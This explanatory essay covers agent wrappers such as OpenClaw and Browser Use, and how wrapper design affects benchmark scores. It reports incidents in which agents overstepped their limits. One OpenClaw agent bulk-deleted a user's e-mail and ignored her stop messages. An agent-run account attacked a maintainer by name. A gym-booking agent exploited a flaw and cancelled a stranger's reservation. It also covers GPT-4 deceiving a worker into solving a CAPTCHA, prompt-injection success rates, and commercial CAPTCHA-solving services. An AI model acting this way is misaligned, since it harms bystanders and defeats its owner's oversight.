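Manus began as a third-party product. A Chinese team led by the entrepreneur Xiao Hong announced it on 6 March 2025 as a general agent that finishes tasks on its own. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Assessing Manus*, it appeared to combine the abilities of Operator and deep research, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the team had trained further. ScrumLaunch's *Manus, a Fully Autonomous AI Agent Unveiled* quotes Ji Yichao of Manus as writing that the team had started with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was now testing Claude 3.7, which Anthropic had released on 24 February. A team with a working agent could try a new model within days or weeks, much less time than it had taken to build the software around the model.

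Few people could use Manus at first. TechNode's *China's AI agent Manus gains traction amid growing demand for autonomous AI* (2025) reported on 7 March that users had to apply for access and that invitation codes were reselling for as much as 100,000 yuan, about $13,900. According to Info-Tech Research Group, the company counted two million people on the waiting list within seven days.

Programmers in the MetaGPT community, which develops open-source agents, responded the same day with a copy called OpenManus. According to its README, four people built it within three hours. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenManus* (2025) dates the repository to 14:08 UTC on 6 March, which is within about 22 hours of Manus's launch if the launch date is in Chinese time. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenManus* (2025) also lists an unrelated repository with the same name and aim, created less than three and a half hours earlier, so someone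 searching by name could easily find the wrong project.

OpenManus attracted attention faster than AutoGPT had. Thompson's *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days* reports more than 16,000 stars in two days. The article is enthusiastic, and demand for an invitation-only product probably inflated the numbers, since the README mainly promoted OpenManus as needing no invitation code.

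In three hours, the OpenManus team wrote a loop, set GPT-4o as the default model, and connected other people's tools. The README's acknowledgments include Browser Use and Anthropic's sample code for computer use, so the parts that operated a browser and a screen already existed. "Better Planning" and "Comprehensive Benchmarks" were still on the to-do list. OpenManus has a publication lag of hours, but without a score to compare with Manus's 57.7% on the hardest GAIA questions, that short lag is little evidence of how closely it matched Manus.

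### Built-in computer use in 2026

By 2026, developers were releasing models that could already operate a computer. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 with computer use built in. It scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of working with ordinary desktop programs, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for the average person. Outsiders no longer had to devise a grid or draw numbers on the screen to get a model to find and click a button.

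Browser Use kept growing anyway. By late January 2026 its repository had 77,321 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its README describes a free basic wrapper, which a user can switch to a model from Google or Anthropic by changing one line, and a paid service. The paid service runs the browsers on the company's own servers, stores files and memory between sessions, and connects to more than a thousand other services, including Gmail and Slack. Lasting memory is also important for assistants that run all the time, like OpenClaw.

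The company also trained its own models for browser tasks. It claims that its hosted model finishes them three to five times faster than other models on average, but the evidence comes from the company itself. This reverses the order of 2023, when outsiders had a wrapper first and waited for a company to supply a model that could use it. It also gives outsiders some of the advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI gained by training models to use a screen.

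Other additions got thinner. Browser Use's founder published browser-harness, described on PyPI as the "simplest, thinnest" way for an agent to control a person's real browser, and another package in whose description an agent is "just a for-loop". The free Browser Use library also includes typed commands, such as `browser-use click 5`, that coding agents like Claude Code can run. An agent whose developer gave it only a terminal can therefore use a browser once its user installs the library.

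The most important additions help agents get access to sites. A model that can operate a page perfectly still fails if the site blocks it, as Walmart did to a NatBot user in 2022, or if it has no account. Browser Use's documentation explains how to run an agent in a browser where the user is already logged in, which the developer of vimGPT had wanted in 2023 so that he could order food with his credit card. Browser Use's paid service offers browsers designed to avoid detection, changes the network address they appear to come from, and solves CAPTCHAs.

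In ARC's test before GPT-4's release, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA while a researcher carried out its browser commands by hand. Three years later, an outside company sold CAPTCHA solving as a feature for any model a customer connected. A developer that tests its model in a closed environment, or on websites that block bots, learns little about what the model can access through such a service.

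## OpenClaw and assistants that run all the time

Most coding and browser agents start when a person gives them a task and stop when the task is done. OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger, keeps running between tasks. It connects a language model to the user's messaging apps, files and shell, and it calls the model both on a timer and whenever a message arrives. The first commit (saved change) in its repository is dated 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Those dates give a lag of zero days, but the project's early history suggests that the match is a coincidence.

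### One message through the Gateway

The core of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a program that runs in the background on the user's computer or on a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single Gateway holds the connections to every messaging service, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. The user can set the operating system to restart the Gateway if it stops. Phones and other computers can connect to the Gateway and give it access to their cameras, screen recordings or location.

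Suppose a user sends the assistant a WhatsApp message asking whether the plumber has written back. The Gateway checks the sender, because by default it ignores strangers until the owner approves them. It then finds the session, the saved record of the conversation, and adds the message to that session's queue. Each session handles one run at a time so that two runs can't change the record at once (OpenClaw's *Agent loop*).

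Next, OpenClaw builds the prompt from its own instructions, a list of skills (written guides to particular jobs), the user's standing notes and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a shell command that searches the inbox. OpenClaw runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model replies with only text. The Gateway then sends that text to WhatsApp, and OpenClaw saves the exchange to disk.

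The middle of this process is the loop that AutoGPT used, with tool calls instead of a fixed text format. The limits are much looser than a chatbot's. By default, one message can start a run of up to 48 hours. When Willison asked his copy in February 2026 what tools it had, the list included running shell commands, editing files, searching the web and controlling a browser.

OpenClaw's long-term memory is a set of text files that the user can open and edit. ClawDocs' *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide, points out that the company supplying the model can see text from these files because OpenClaw puts it into prompts. By default, OpenClaw also sends pieces of the files to OpenAI to create embeddings for search.

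In the owner's main session, OpenClaw runs tools directly on the computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. A command can therefore do as much as it could in Open Interpreter, but the owner can send the request from a phone, with nobody at the computer to watch the code run.

### What the timer adds

OpenClaw puts an ordinary autonomy loop inside a second one, which keeps running after each task ends:

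```
repeat forever:
    event   = wait_for(message or timer)
    history = load(conversation + notes)
    run_loop(history)       # ask model, run commands, until only text is left
    save(history)
    send the reply, if there is anything to report
```

The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* uses this structure to explain why the program feels autonomous. A clock produces an event, the Gateway queues it, and the model receives a prompt as usual, rather than starting on its own between messages.

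OpenClaw calls the timed run the heartbeat. It happens every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic login methods. The standard prompt, published in OpenClaw's documentation, tells the model to read a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. It also tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, which guards against the invention of work that BabyAGI's design encouraged. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word and OpenClaw discards the message. A checklist might include checks for urgent unread e-mail every half hour and upcoming meetings every two hours.

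If the checklist file is missing, OpenClaw's heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do. By default, OpenClaw doesn't forward the result to any messaging app, so the assistant can act every half hour without notifying anyone. The user can ask the agent to rewrite the checklist, in which case the model writes some of its own later instructions.

An assistant that runs all the time also costs money when nobody is using it. A heartbeat every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day. OpenClaw's developers estimate that a run with the full conversation history sends about 100,000 tokens, which comes to 4.8 million a day. At Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, that is $24 a day before any discount for repeated text. Starting a fresh session each time cuts the input to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per run and the cost to roughly $0.50 to $1.20 a day, but the model then loses the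 conversation history that might help it judge what matters.

An assistant that checks an inbox all day also gives attackers more chances, because anyone who knows the owner's address can e-mail text to the model repeatedly. According to Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the success rate of prompt injection against the model was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A program that reads every incoming message for months is closer to the hundred-attempt case than to the single attempt a person risks by pasting one document into a chat window.

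### Did Opus 4.5 prompt OpenClaw?

Willison (2026) extracted every version of the README's first line from the repository's history, with the time of each change. The main versions are below, shortened, with the number of days from the release of Opus 4.5 to each change.

| Date | Name and description | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay, WhatsApp Relay CLI | 0 |
| 25 November | Warelay, send, receive and auto-reply on WhatsApp | 1 |
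| 3 December | CLAWDIS, WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents | 9 |
| 8 December | CLAWDIS, WhatsApp & Telegram Gateway for AI Agents | 14 |
| 19 December | CLAWDIS, Personal AI Assistant | 25 |
| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT, Personal AI Assistant | 41 |
| 27 January | Moltbot, Personal AI Assistant | 64 |
| 30 January | OpenClaw, Personal AI Assistant | 67 |

The first version was a command-line program for passing messages to and from WhatsApp. AI first appeared in its description nine days later, and the project was first described as an assistant 16 days after that.

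The time of the first commit also casts doubt on the idea that Steinberger was reacting to the model. He made it at 11:23 in Central Europe, which is 2:23 in the morning in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announces the model as available "today" without giving a time, and Willison, who lives in the United States, wrote that it came out "this morning". Unless Anthropic released the model in the middle of the night there, Steinberger committed his code first, and the lag is negative by a few hours. He could have had early access, since Willison had been using a preview that weekend, but nothing in Steinberger's account suggests it.

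That account, an OpenClaw blog post from January 2026, describes "a weekend project" that began as "WhatsApp Relay". The 24th was a Monday, so if Steinberger meant the phrase literally, he started at least a day before the release. According to a secondhand account on the blog of MindStudio, a software company, he wanted the relay because he had gone to get something to eat while several coding agents were running on his computer and had no way to check on them from his phone. He described the relay to a model and had a working one within an hour.

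On this account, the coding agents came first and OpenClaw was a way to reach them. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* also reports that the early setups mostly let people run Claude Code through WhatsApp. Claude Code had been public since February 2025, so anyone could have built such a relay up to nine months earlier. OpenClaw's lag from Claude Code's release is 273 days.

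Models were coming out so often that the coincidence is less remarkable. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3 had both appeared in the week before Opus 4.5. A repository created on almost any day of that week would have followed some frontier release by a few days. The closer together releases are, the weaker a short lag is as evidence of cause.

Willison's own experience also suggests that the new model wasn't essential. When his preview of Opus 4.5 expired partway through a large programming job, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He still thought Opus 4.5 was an excellent model, and one person's project isn't enough to rule out a difference. Better models may well have helped OpenClaw spread in January, since fewer people would have recommended an assistant that often failed. In that case, Opus 4.5 would help explain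 why people took up OpenClaw 67 days after the model's release, but not why the program was created.

Two dates could cause an automated count to get the lag wrong. Willison had earlier given 25 November as the date of the first commit, which would make the lag one day. The identifier developers use to call Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, and a program that treated this as the release date would calculate a lag of 23 days.

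### Uptake

OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026, while it was changing names. Steinberger had called his assistant Clawd, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. By the time he announced the name OpenClaw, the project had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in a week. On 15 February, Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, 600 contributors and 10,000 commits, or about 120 commits a day since the first one.

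AutoGPT had passed 100,000 stars 36 days after Richards created its repository and 22 days after its public release. OpenClaw took longer, up to 67 days from its first commit, or 42 from the day its README first described an assistant. Much of that time came before OpenClaw was widely known, so it doesn't measure how fast the program spread once people noticed it. OpenClaw may well have grown faster than AutoGPT once it was famous, and it was still gaining about 5,100 stars a day between 30 January and 15 February, after the first rush.

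For both programs, stars measure interest rather than use. OpenClaw takes some effort to install and needs a computer that stays on, so many people who starred it probably never ran it. Contributors are a better sign of use, and the two projects had similar numbers of them relative to stars. OpenClaw had one contributor for every 327 stars in mid-February, and AutoGPT had one for every 447 in mid-April 2023. But AI has made contributor counts less reliable too. OpenClaw's developers welcome contributions written with AI, and the contributor list in a copy of its README from August 2026 includes an account called "claude" and several whose names end in "[bot]".

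Other signs of demand are just as hard to interpret. Shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, rose as much as 42% over two days in February. The Telegraph attributed the rise to talk of running OpenClaw on the computers. Reuters also pointed to the chief executive's purchase of shares, and two traders told it that the cause was unclear. Karpathy wrote that he had bought a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, to experiment with programs like OpenClaw, and that the shop assistant told him Mac Minis were selling very well.

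Karpathy was reluctant to run OpenClaw itself, but he liked the idea and called programs of this type "Claws". He considered them a new layer on top of agents, as agents had been a new layer on top of language models. OpenClaw was itself an outsider's wrapper, and within weeks of its becoming popular, other outsiders were writing smaller versions, some of them designed more cautiously. Karpathy singled out NanoClaw, which runs everything in containers (a type of sandbox) by default and has a core of about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to check.

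### What went wrong

Some users found that the assistant did things they had not asked for. In February 2026 one of them, Summer Yue, told OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortened the conversation history and dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting e-mail in bulk. She messaged it repeatedly over three minutes to tell it to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

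Her instruction was only a sentence in the model's input, so anything that rewrote the input could remove it. OpenClaw also has approval gates for shell commands, and programmers can add code that blocks a tool call before it runs. Both are part of the wrapper, so compaction can't delete them. The queue may explain why her messages had no effect. OpenClaw handles one run per session at a time and, depending on the settings, a message that arrives during a run may wait until the run ends.

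The other two episodes affected people who had not chosen to use an agent. In February, an account that seemed to run on OpenClaw proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal after recognising it as the work of an AI. The account then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. It later apologised but kept making proposals to other projects. Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to force code into the library by damaging his reputation, and he knew of no earlier case outside a laboratory.

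It is uncertain how much of this the agent did alone. Hacker News readers were sceptical, and Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well behave this way unprompted but noted that a person could easily have told it to. The account's anonymous owner later contacted Shambaugh. Outsiders can't distinguish a post by an agent acting alone from one that someone requested, so the episode is better evidence of what people can easily do with such agents than of what the agents do by themselves.

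A case from August 2026 is better documented because the owner's request and the agent's reports are known. An Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a popular gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. The man then asked about moving up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation and tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first on the list, which moved its owner from fourth to third.

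He asked the agent to undo the change, and it replied that it couldn't, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. He then had it write an e-mail warning the software's developer about the flaw. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident database, classifies the harm as unfair access to classes. Neither Anthropic nor the software developer had responded to Engadget, so the story depends on the man's account and the messages he shared.

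The agent described its cancellation as a test, but it ran the test on a live system because its wrapper let it send requests there. Steinberger had called security the project's top priority in January and warned users that nobody had solved prompt injection. That warning is about attackers who trick an agent, and doesn't cover cases where the owner makes an ordinary request and the agent chooses a harmful way to meet it.

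### When the developers followed

Willison picked out two features that made OpenClaw attractive. People could control their computer from a phone, and the agent could work on a schedule. Anthropic added both in February 2026. On 24 February it released Remote Control, which lets a user send prompts from a phone or browser to a Claude Code session on their own machine. The next day it announced scheduled tasks for Cowork, its general-purpose agent.

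| OpenClaw's stage | Date | Lead over Remote Control (24 February 2026) | Lead over Cowork's scheduled tasks (25 February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commit, as a WhatsApp relay | 24 November 2025 | 92 days | 93 days |
| README describes a personal assistant | 19 December 2025 | 67 | 68 |
| Takes the name OpenClaw | 30 January 2026 | 25 | 26 |

The first row is a fair comparison for Remote Control, since Steinberger built a relay between a phone and a computer in November. It overstates the lead for scheduled tasks, because a relay can't start work by itself. The README's description changed on 19 December, which roughly marks the day OpenClaw became an assistant. Counting from that date gives a lead of about 68 days.

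Anthropic's versions were also more limited. When Willison tried Remote Control, he had to approve every new action, and it often failed with errors. Cowork's tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the desktop app was open. OpenClaw also needs a machine that is awake, so its users bought Mac Minis, but it runs as a background service and can live on a rented server. If an equivalent must run around the clock without an open app, Anthropic had not matched OpenClaw by 25 February, and OpenClaw's lead was longer than 68 days.

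Anthropic has since added scheduling to Claude Code, which had no documented way to schedule tasks when Willison wrote. A session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, and each waits until Claude has finished its current turn (Anthropic). In the desktop app, local tasks still run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, although a setting can keep the computer from sleeping when idle.

OpenClaw's lead over OpenAI is harder to define. On 15 February, nine days before Remote Control came out, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. By August, OpenAI was one of the foundation's sponsors. OpenClaw had been a third-party wrapper for its first 83 days, but with its creator at OpenAI, measuring its lead over any later OpenAI assistant would partly mean comparing OpenAI with one of its own employees.

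Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy in April 2026 so that subscribers could no longer use their Claude plans directly in outside wrappers such as OpenClaw, The Indian Express reports. Other options remained, including paying for each call through the API. Four months later, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation was still running on Claude.

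## How much a wrapper adds, and how long that takes to show

By 2026, outsiders seldom had to write a new wrapper to run a new model as an agent. Wrappers such as Browser Use and mini-swe-agent can switch to a new model almost immediately, so the publication lag can be zero days. It takes longer to learn how well the model works as an agent, because a wrapper can run a new model and still use it badly.

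This second delay, the elicitation lag, ends when a wrapper gets close to the best the model can do on a task. If a better wrapper arrives three months after release, anyone who relied on the first scores has underestimated the model for those three months.

### Support on the day of release

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Selected organisations got the model that day, and ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to follow over the next few days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The same day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize had tested Astra in two different wrappers, so this outside organisation must have had access before the announcement and was running the model in a loop before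 most developers could call it.

Testers often get early access, so this case doesn't show how quickly ordinary wrappers add a model. The belief that same-day support is now normal rests mainly on individual examples and on how little work it takes. Measuring how common it is would require the dated release notes of many wrappers.

Support for a model can also be incomplete, even when the model would appear on a list of supported models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested several companies' models in Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect could already call Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it left out a setting the model needed to use Google's search together with other tools, so Starace had to patch the program. Runs with Anthropic's models sometimes failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's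 own software library couldn't read.

### How to measure the elicitation lag

The method is to hold the model fixed, vary the wrapper, and record the best score by date:

```
best(t)  = highest score any wrapper has reached with the model by day t
ceiling  = highest score any wrapper has reached with the model so far
lag      = first day t on which best(t) ≥ 0.9 × ceiling
```

The 90% threshold is a choice, and a study should state it in advance. Suppose a simple wrapper scores 40% with a new model on the day of release. Other wrappers raise the best score to 48% on day 20, 58% on day 75 and 60% on day 160. The ceiling is 60%, so the threshold is 54%. The best score first passes 54% on day 75, so the elicitation lag is 75 days.

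If somebody then reaches 70% on day 300, the threshold rises to 63% and the lag becomes 300 days, although the first 160 days are unchanged. The true maximum is unknown, and the best measured score can only go up, so the lag can only get longer. Recent models will therefore look fast, as they do with publication lags. Counting only the scores from each model's first 180 days makes old and new models comparable, but misses later discoveries. The problem disappears when a wrapper gets close to 100%, since no later one can do much better on that test.

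The comparison also needs to use the same model version and the same tasks, and to report the time and money each wrapper used beside its score. A wrapper that makes ten attempts at every task and submits the most promising one will usually beat a wrapper that makes one attempt. That gain is real, but the extra attempts use more time or money.

Luck also raises the best score. Suppose ten teams write equally good wrappers, each of which would solve 60% of 500 tasks on average. Chance would typically move each result by about two points, and the highest of the ten would probably be about three points above 60%. As more teams submit, the best score tends to rise slowly even if the wrappers are no better.

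Public leaderboards are better evidence of how long a wrapper's gain takes to appear because they supply dates, but their entries differ in budget and method. Controlled experiments are better for measuring the size of the gain because they fix the conditions, though they usually test every wrapper at about the same time.

### From 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified

The best-known example of a large gain comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). In a simple wrapper, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 real software faults. The best public wrapper known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

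The simple wrapper made one attempt per fault and had no prompts written for this benchmark. The strongest public wrappers often gave the model separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again, and some used much more computation. The 29-point difference therefore combines the effects of better software, more computation and knowledge of the benchmark. The wrappers also came from different teams, so the comparison isn't controlled.

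The 62.2% entry is from 2024, and Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June of that year, so outsiders took at most about six months to nearly double the simple wrapper's score. Anthropic released an improved model under the same name in October 2024. If the entry used that version, they took at most about ten weeks.

Because of the uncertainty, the researchers made two forecasts of future models' scores. They based the low one only on results from their simple wrapper and added leaderboard results for the high one. The leaderboard results follow the public frontier more closely, but almost every one comes from a different wrapper.

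### Three wrappers on GAIA

Starace's experiment is a more careful comparison. Starace published the predictions and design before collecting data, then ran five models in three wrappers on GAIA, the set of assistant questions on which Hugging Face tested its copy of deep research. In the first wrapper, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles: splitting up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing the progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

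Each combination attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the middle level, three times each. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst wrapper, excluding runs that failed because of Anthropic's unreadable error code.

| Model | Level 1 gap | Level 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
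| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On level 2 questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the wrapper. This held for Anthropic's models at level 1, but at level 2 the strongest of them had the largest gap between wrappers. The wrapper hardly affected GPT-5.5 at either level, so which company trained a model mattered more than how capable the model was.

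The best wrapper also differed between models. A wrapper that planned first and then acted gave Gemini its highest level 2 score, 86%, at 23 cents per correct answer, the lowest cost of any combination at that level. The same wrapper gave Haiku its lowest score on the easy questions, 22.6%. Testing with only that wrapper would have overstated the difference between the two models.

The 28-point figure needs some caution, because Opus's level 2 gap falls to 14 points if the failed runs count as wrong answers. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the error came from the company's software, but it would favor the two newer wrappers if the failures were mostly on harder questions. Part of the gain may also come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace considers the comparison between the two planning wrappers cleaner.

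Every model also ran with reasoning switched off, to control costs. Reasoning lets a model write out private working before it replies. A wrapper that makes a model plan first may provide some of the same benefit, so the gaps could well be smaller with reasoning on.

The experiment measures how much a wrapper can add but not how long the lag is, because Starace tested all three at once. It does suggest where the lag comes from. ReAct dates from 2022, and AutoGPT was prompting models for plans in 2023, so the ideas behind these wrappers were years older than the models. For Opus 4.7, the lag would be the time it took somebody to try a second wrapper.

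### ARC-AGI-3 and the developer's own settings

A case from July 2026 shows this kind of delay. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official wrapper.

In ARC-AGI-3 the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. The official wrapper discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The wrapper also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

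OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not the share of games it wins. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score. But both settings were already part of ChatGPT and Codex, and other developers could turn them on through the API. Improving the wrapper only required noticing that the old one discarded information. OpenAI published the result on 29 July, so the elicitation lag on this benchmark lasted at least until the company had run the test.

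ARC Prize then tested the same kind of change on the next model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same simple wrapper for every company's models, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction. ARC Prize ran both on a set of games it doesn't publish, with different limits on how much the model reasons:

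| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than the Standard harness at every setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize found that, on the 167 combinations of game and effort that both wrappers solved, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

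Reporters almost immediately began comparing scores from different wrappers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Of the 92-point difference in the headlines, 55 points are between Sol and Astra in the Standard harness, and the other 37 are between Astra's scores in the two wrappers.

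Astra's elicitation lag on this test was zero days from the announcement, and negative for developers who got API access later. No later wrapper can lengthen it, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost nothing to improve. Sol's lag was longer because nobody had published a test with the right settings when the model came out. After July, ARC Prize had a reason to include those settings, and it now reports both results for each model.

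The change also depended on the model's developer in a way that the SWE-bench wrappers did not. Outsiders can set OpenAI's API to keep Astra's reasoning, but they can't read that reasoning or write their own version of it. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is still the fairer way to compare companies, and that a truly general AI should manage without special treatment. A developer who wants to know what customers can do with Astra would look at the scores from the other harness.

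ARC Prize also put Astra in a third wrapper, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. The model made its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. In 2023, a wrapper's developers would have written such tools themselves.

### Does training replace the wrapper?

Elaborate wrappers may no longer add much if models can write their own tools and plan their own work. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, tested this on machine learning engineering tasks from MLE-bench. The benchmark is built from contests on the site Kaggle, where people compete to train the most accurate model. An agent gets a medal if its entry would have placed high enough against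 the human competitors.

The first comparison was between two ways of using the same model. In one, the model received the task as text and replied with a complete program, and the wrapper ran it and sent back any errors. In the other, the model could open files, run commands and test its work as it went. The second made the largest difference of anything tested.

Further additions helped little. The researchers tried four ways of choosing which earlier attempt to improve, and found no significant difference between them. They then gave a single agent, which they called Malena, a whole day to work on its own, with only a few simple tools and a short prompt to continue whenever it stopped. On a set of 14 tasks, Malena won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when it could hand work to helper agents, 52.4% when three copies ran in parallel, and 33.3% when the three copies could message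 each other. Malena's uncertainty range was 48.2% to 62.9%, so only large differences are meaningful.

Malena also matched or beat four published wrappers built for this kind of work in every pairing with a strong model. All five ran with the same hardware, time limit and models. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals on 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other four. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate wrappers had a higher average, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

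Malena's simple approach, a single session, cost $12.12 per run in model calls with GLM 5.2 because it kept resending its growing history, the same problem Bolin described for Codex. A wrapper that started new sessions along the way cost $1.95. The researchers estimated that a day's use of the graphics processor costs $24 to $85, so the saving is small for this work, but it could matter for agents that need less hardware.

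The paper also cites work by Sghaier and colleagues, who followed 35 releases of software-engineering wrappers with the model held fixed and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. Their design is close to what measuring the elicitation lag requires, and the result suggests that a good basic wrapper may already be near the ceiling for that kind of task.

Malena is itself a wrapper, and its access to files and a shell accounted for most of the gain, so these results don't show that models need no wrapper. Brilliantov and colleagues infer that training now does what the wrapper used to do from the pattern across models. For instance, the final versions of DeepSeek V4 gained more from direct access to the computer than the preview versions had. They did not train any models to test this explanation.

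For the training experiment in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household jobs such as putting a cooled bottle on a counter. They wrote three wrappers that gave the model increasing amounts of help. The first had a one-line description of each tool, the second also listed the actions possible at each step, and the third added detailed instructions and a reminder of what the model was holding.

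The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning. Some trained with a helpful wrapper, while others trained with the simplest one and got a helpful wrapper only at the test. Adding the wrapper late recovered little of the benefit of training with it. Under one training method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.7 points lower when it got the second wrapper only at the test than when it trained with it, and 22.5 points lower with the third.

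Some extra training closed part of the gap. The smaller model scored 67.6% when it was given the most helpful wrapper only at test time, and 75.9% after further training with that wrapper, using a fifth of the original training budget. A model trained with that wrapper from the start still scored 6.2 points higher.

Training could also make a model dependent on details of its tools. Kim and colleagues renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into five, without changing what they did. One version of the larger model, trained in the simplest wrapper, then succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model before this training. Models trained with the most helpful wrapper adapted better, though one still fell from 86.9% to 69.6%.

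On this evidence, training and the wrapper work best together. This supports Open Interpreter's switch to imitating the developers' own wrappers. If a developer keeps its wrapper private, outsiders have to find a good interface by experiment, which probably lengthens the elicitation lag.

### Whether this holds for closed frontier models

The strongest evidence for simple wrappers comes from open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Brilliantov and colleagues tested GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4, but no closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim and colleagues tested one closed model, GPT-5 Mini, and did not train it. On the hardest household tasks, GPT-5 Mini's success rate rose from 17.1% in the simplest wrapper to 61.0% in the most helpful one, so an outside wrapper still added a great deal. But the helpful wrappers used the simulator to list every possible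 action, and an agent on a real website would have no such list. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium open models.

Closed models probably resemble the strong open ones in programming, where developers have done much of their agent training. OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3 also fits the training result. The company says it trains its models to keep their reasoning and compact long histories, and Sol did badly in a wrapper that did neither. But this is OpenAI's interpretation of its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check it.

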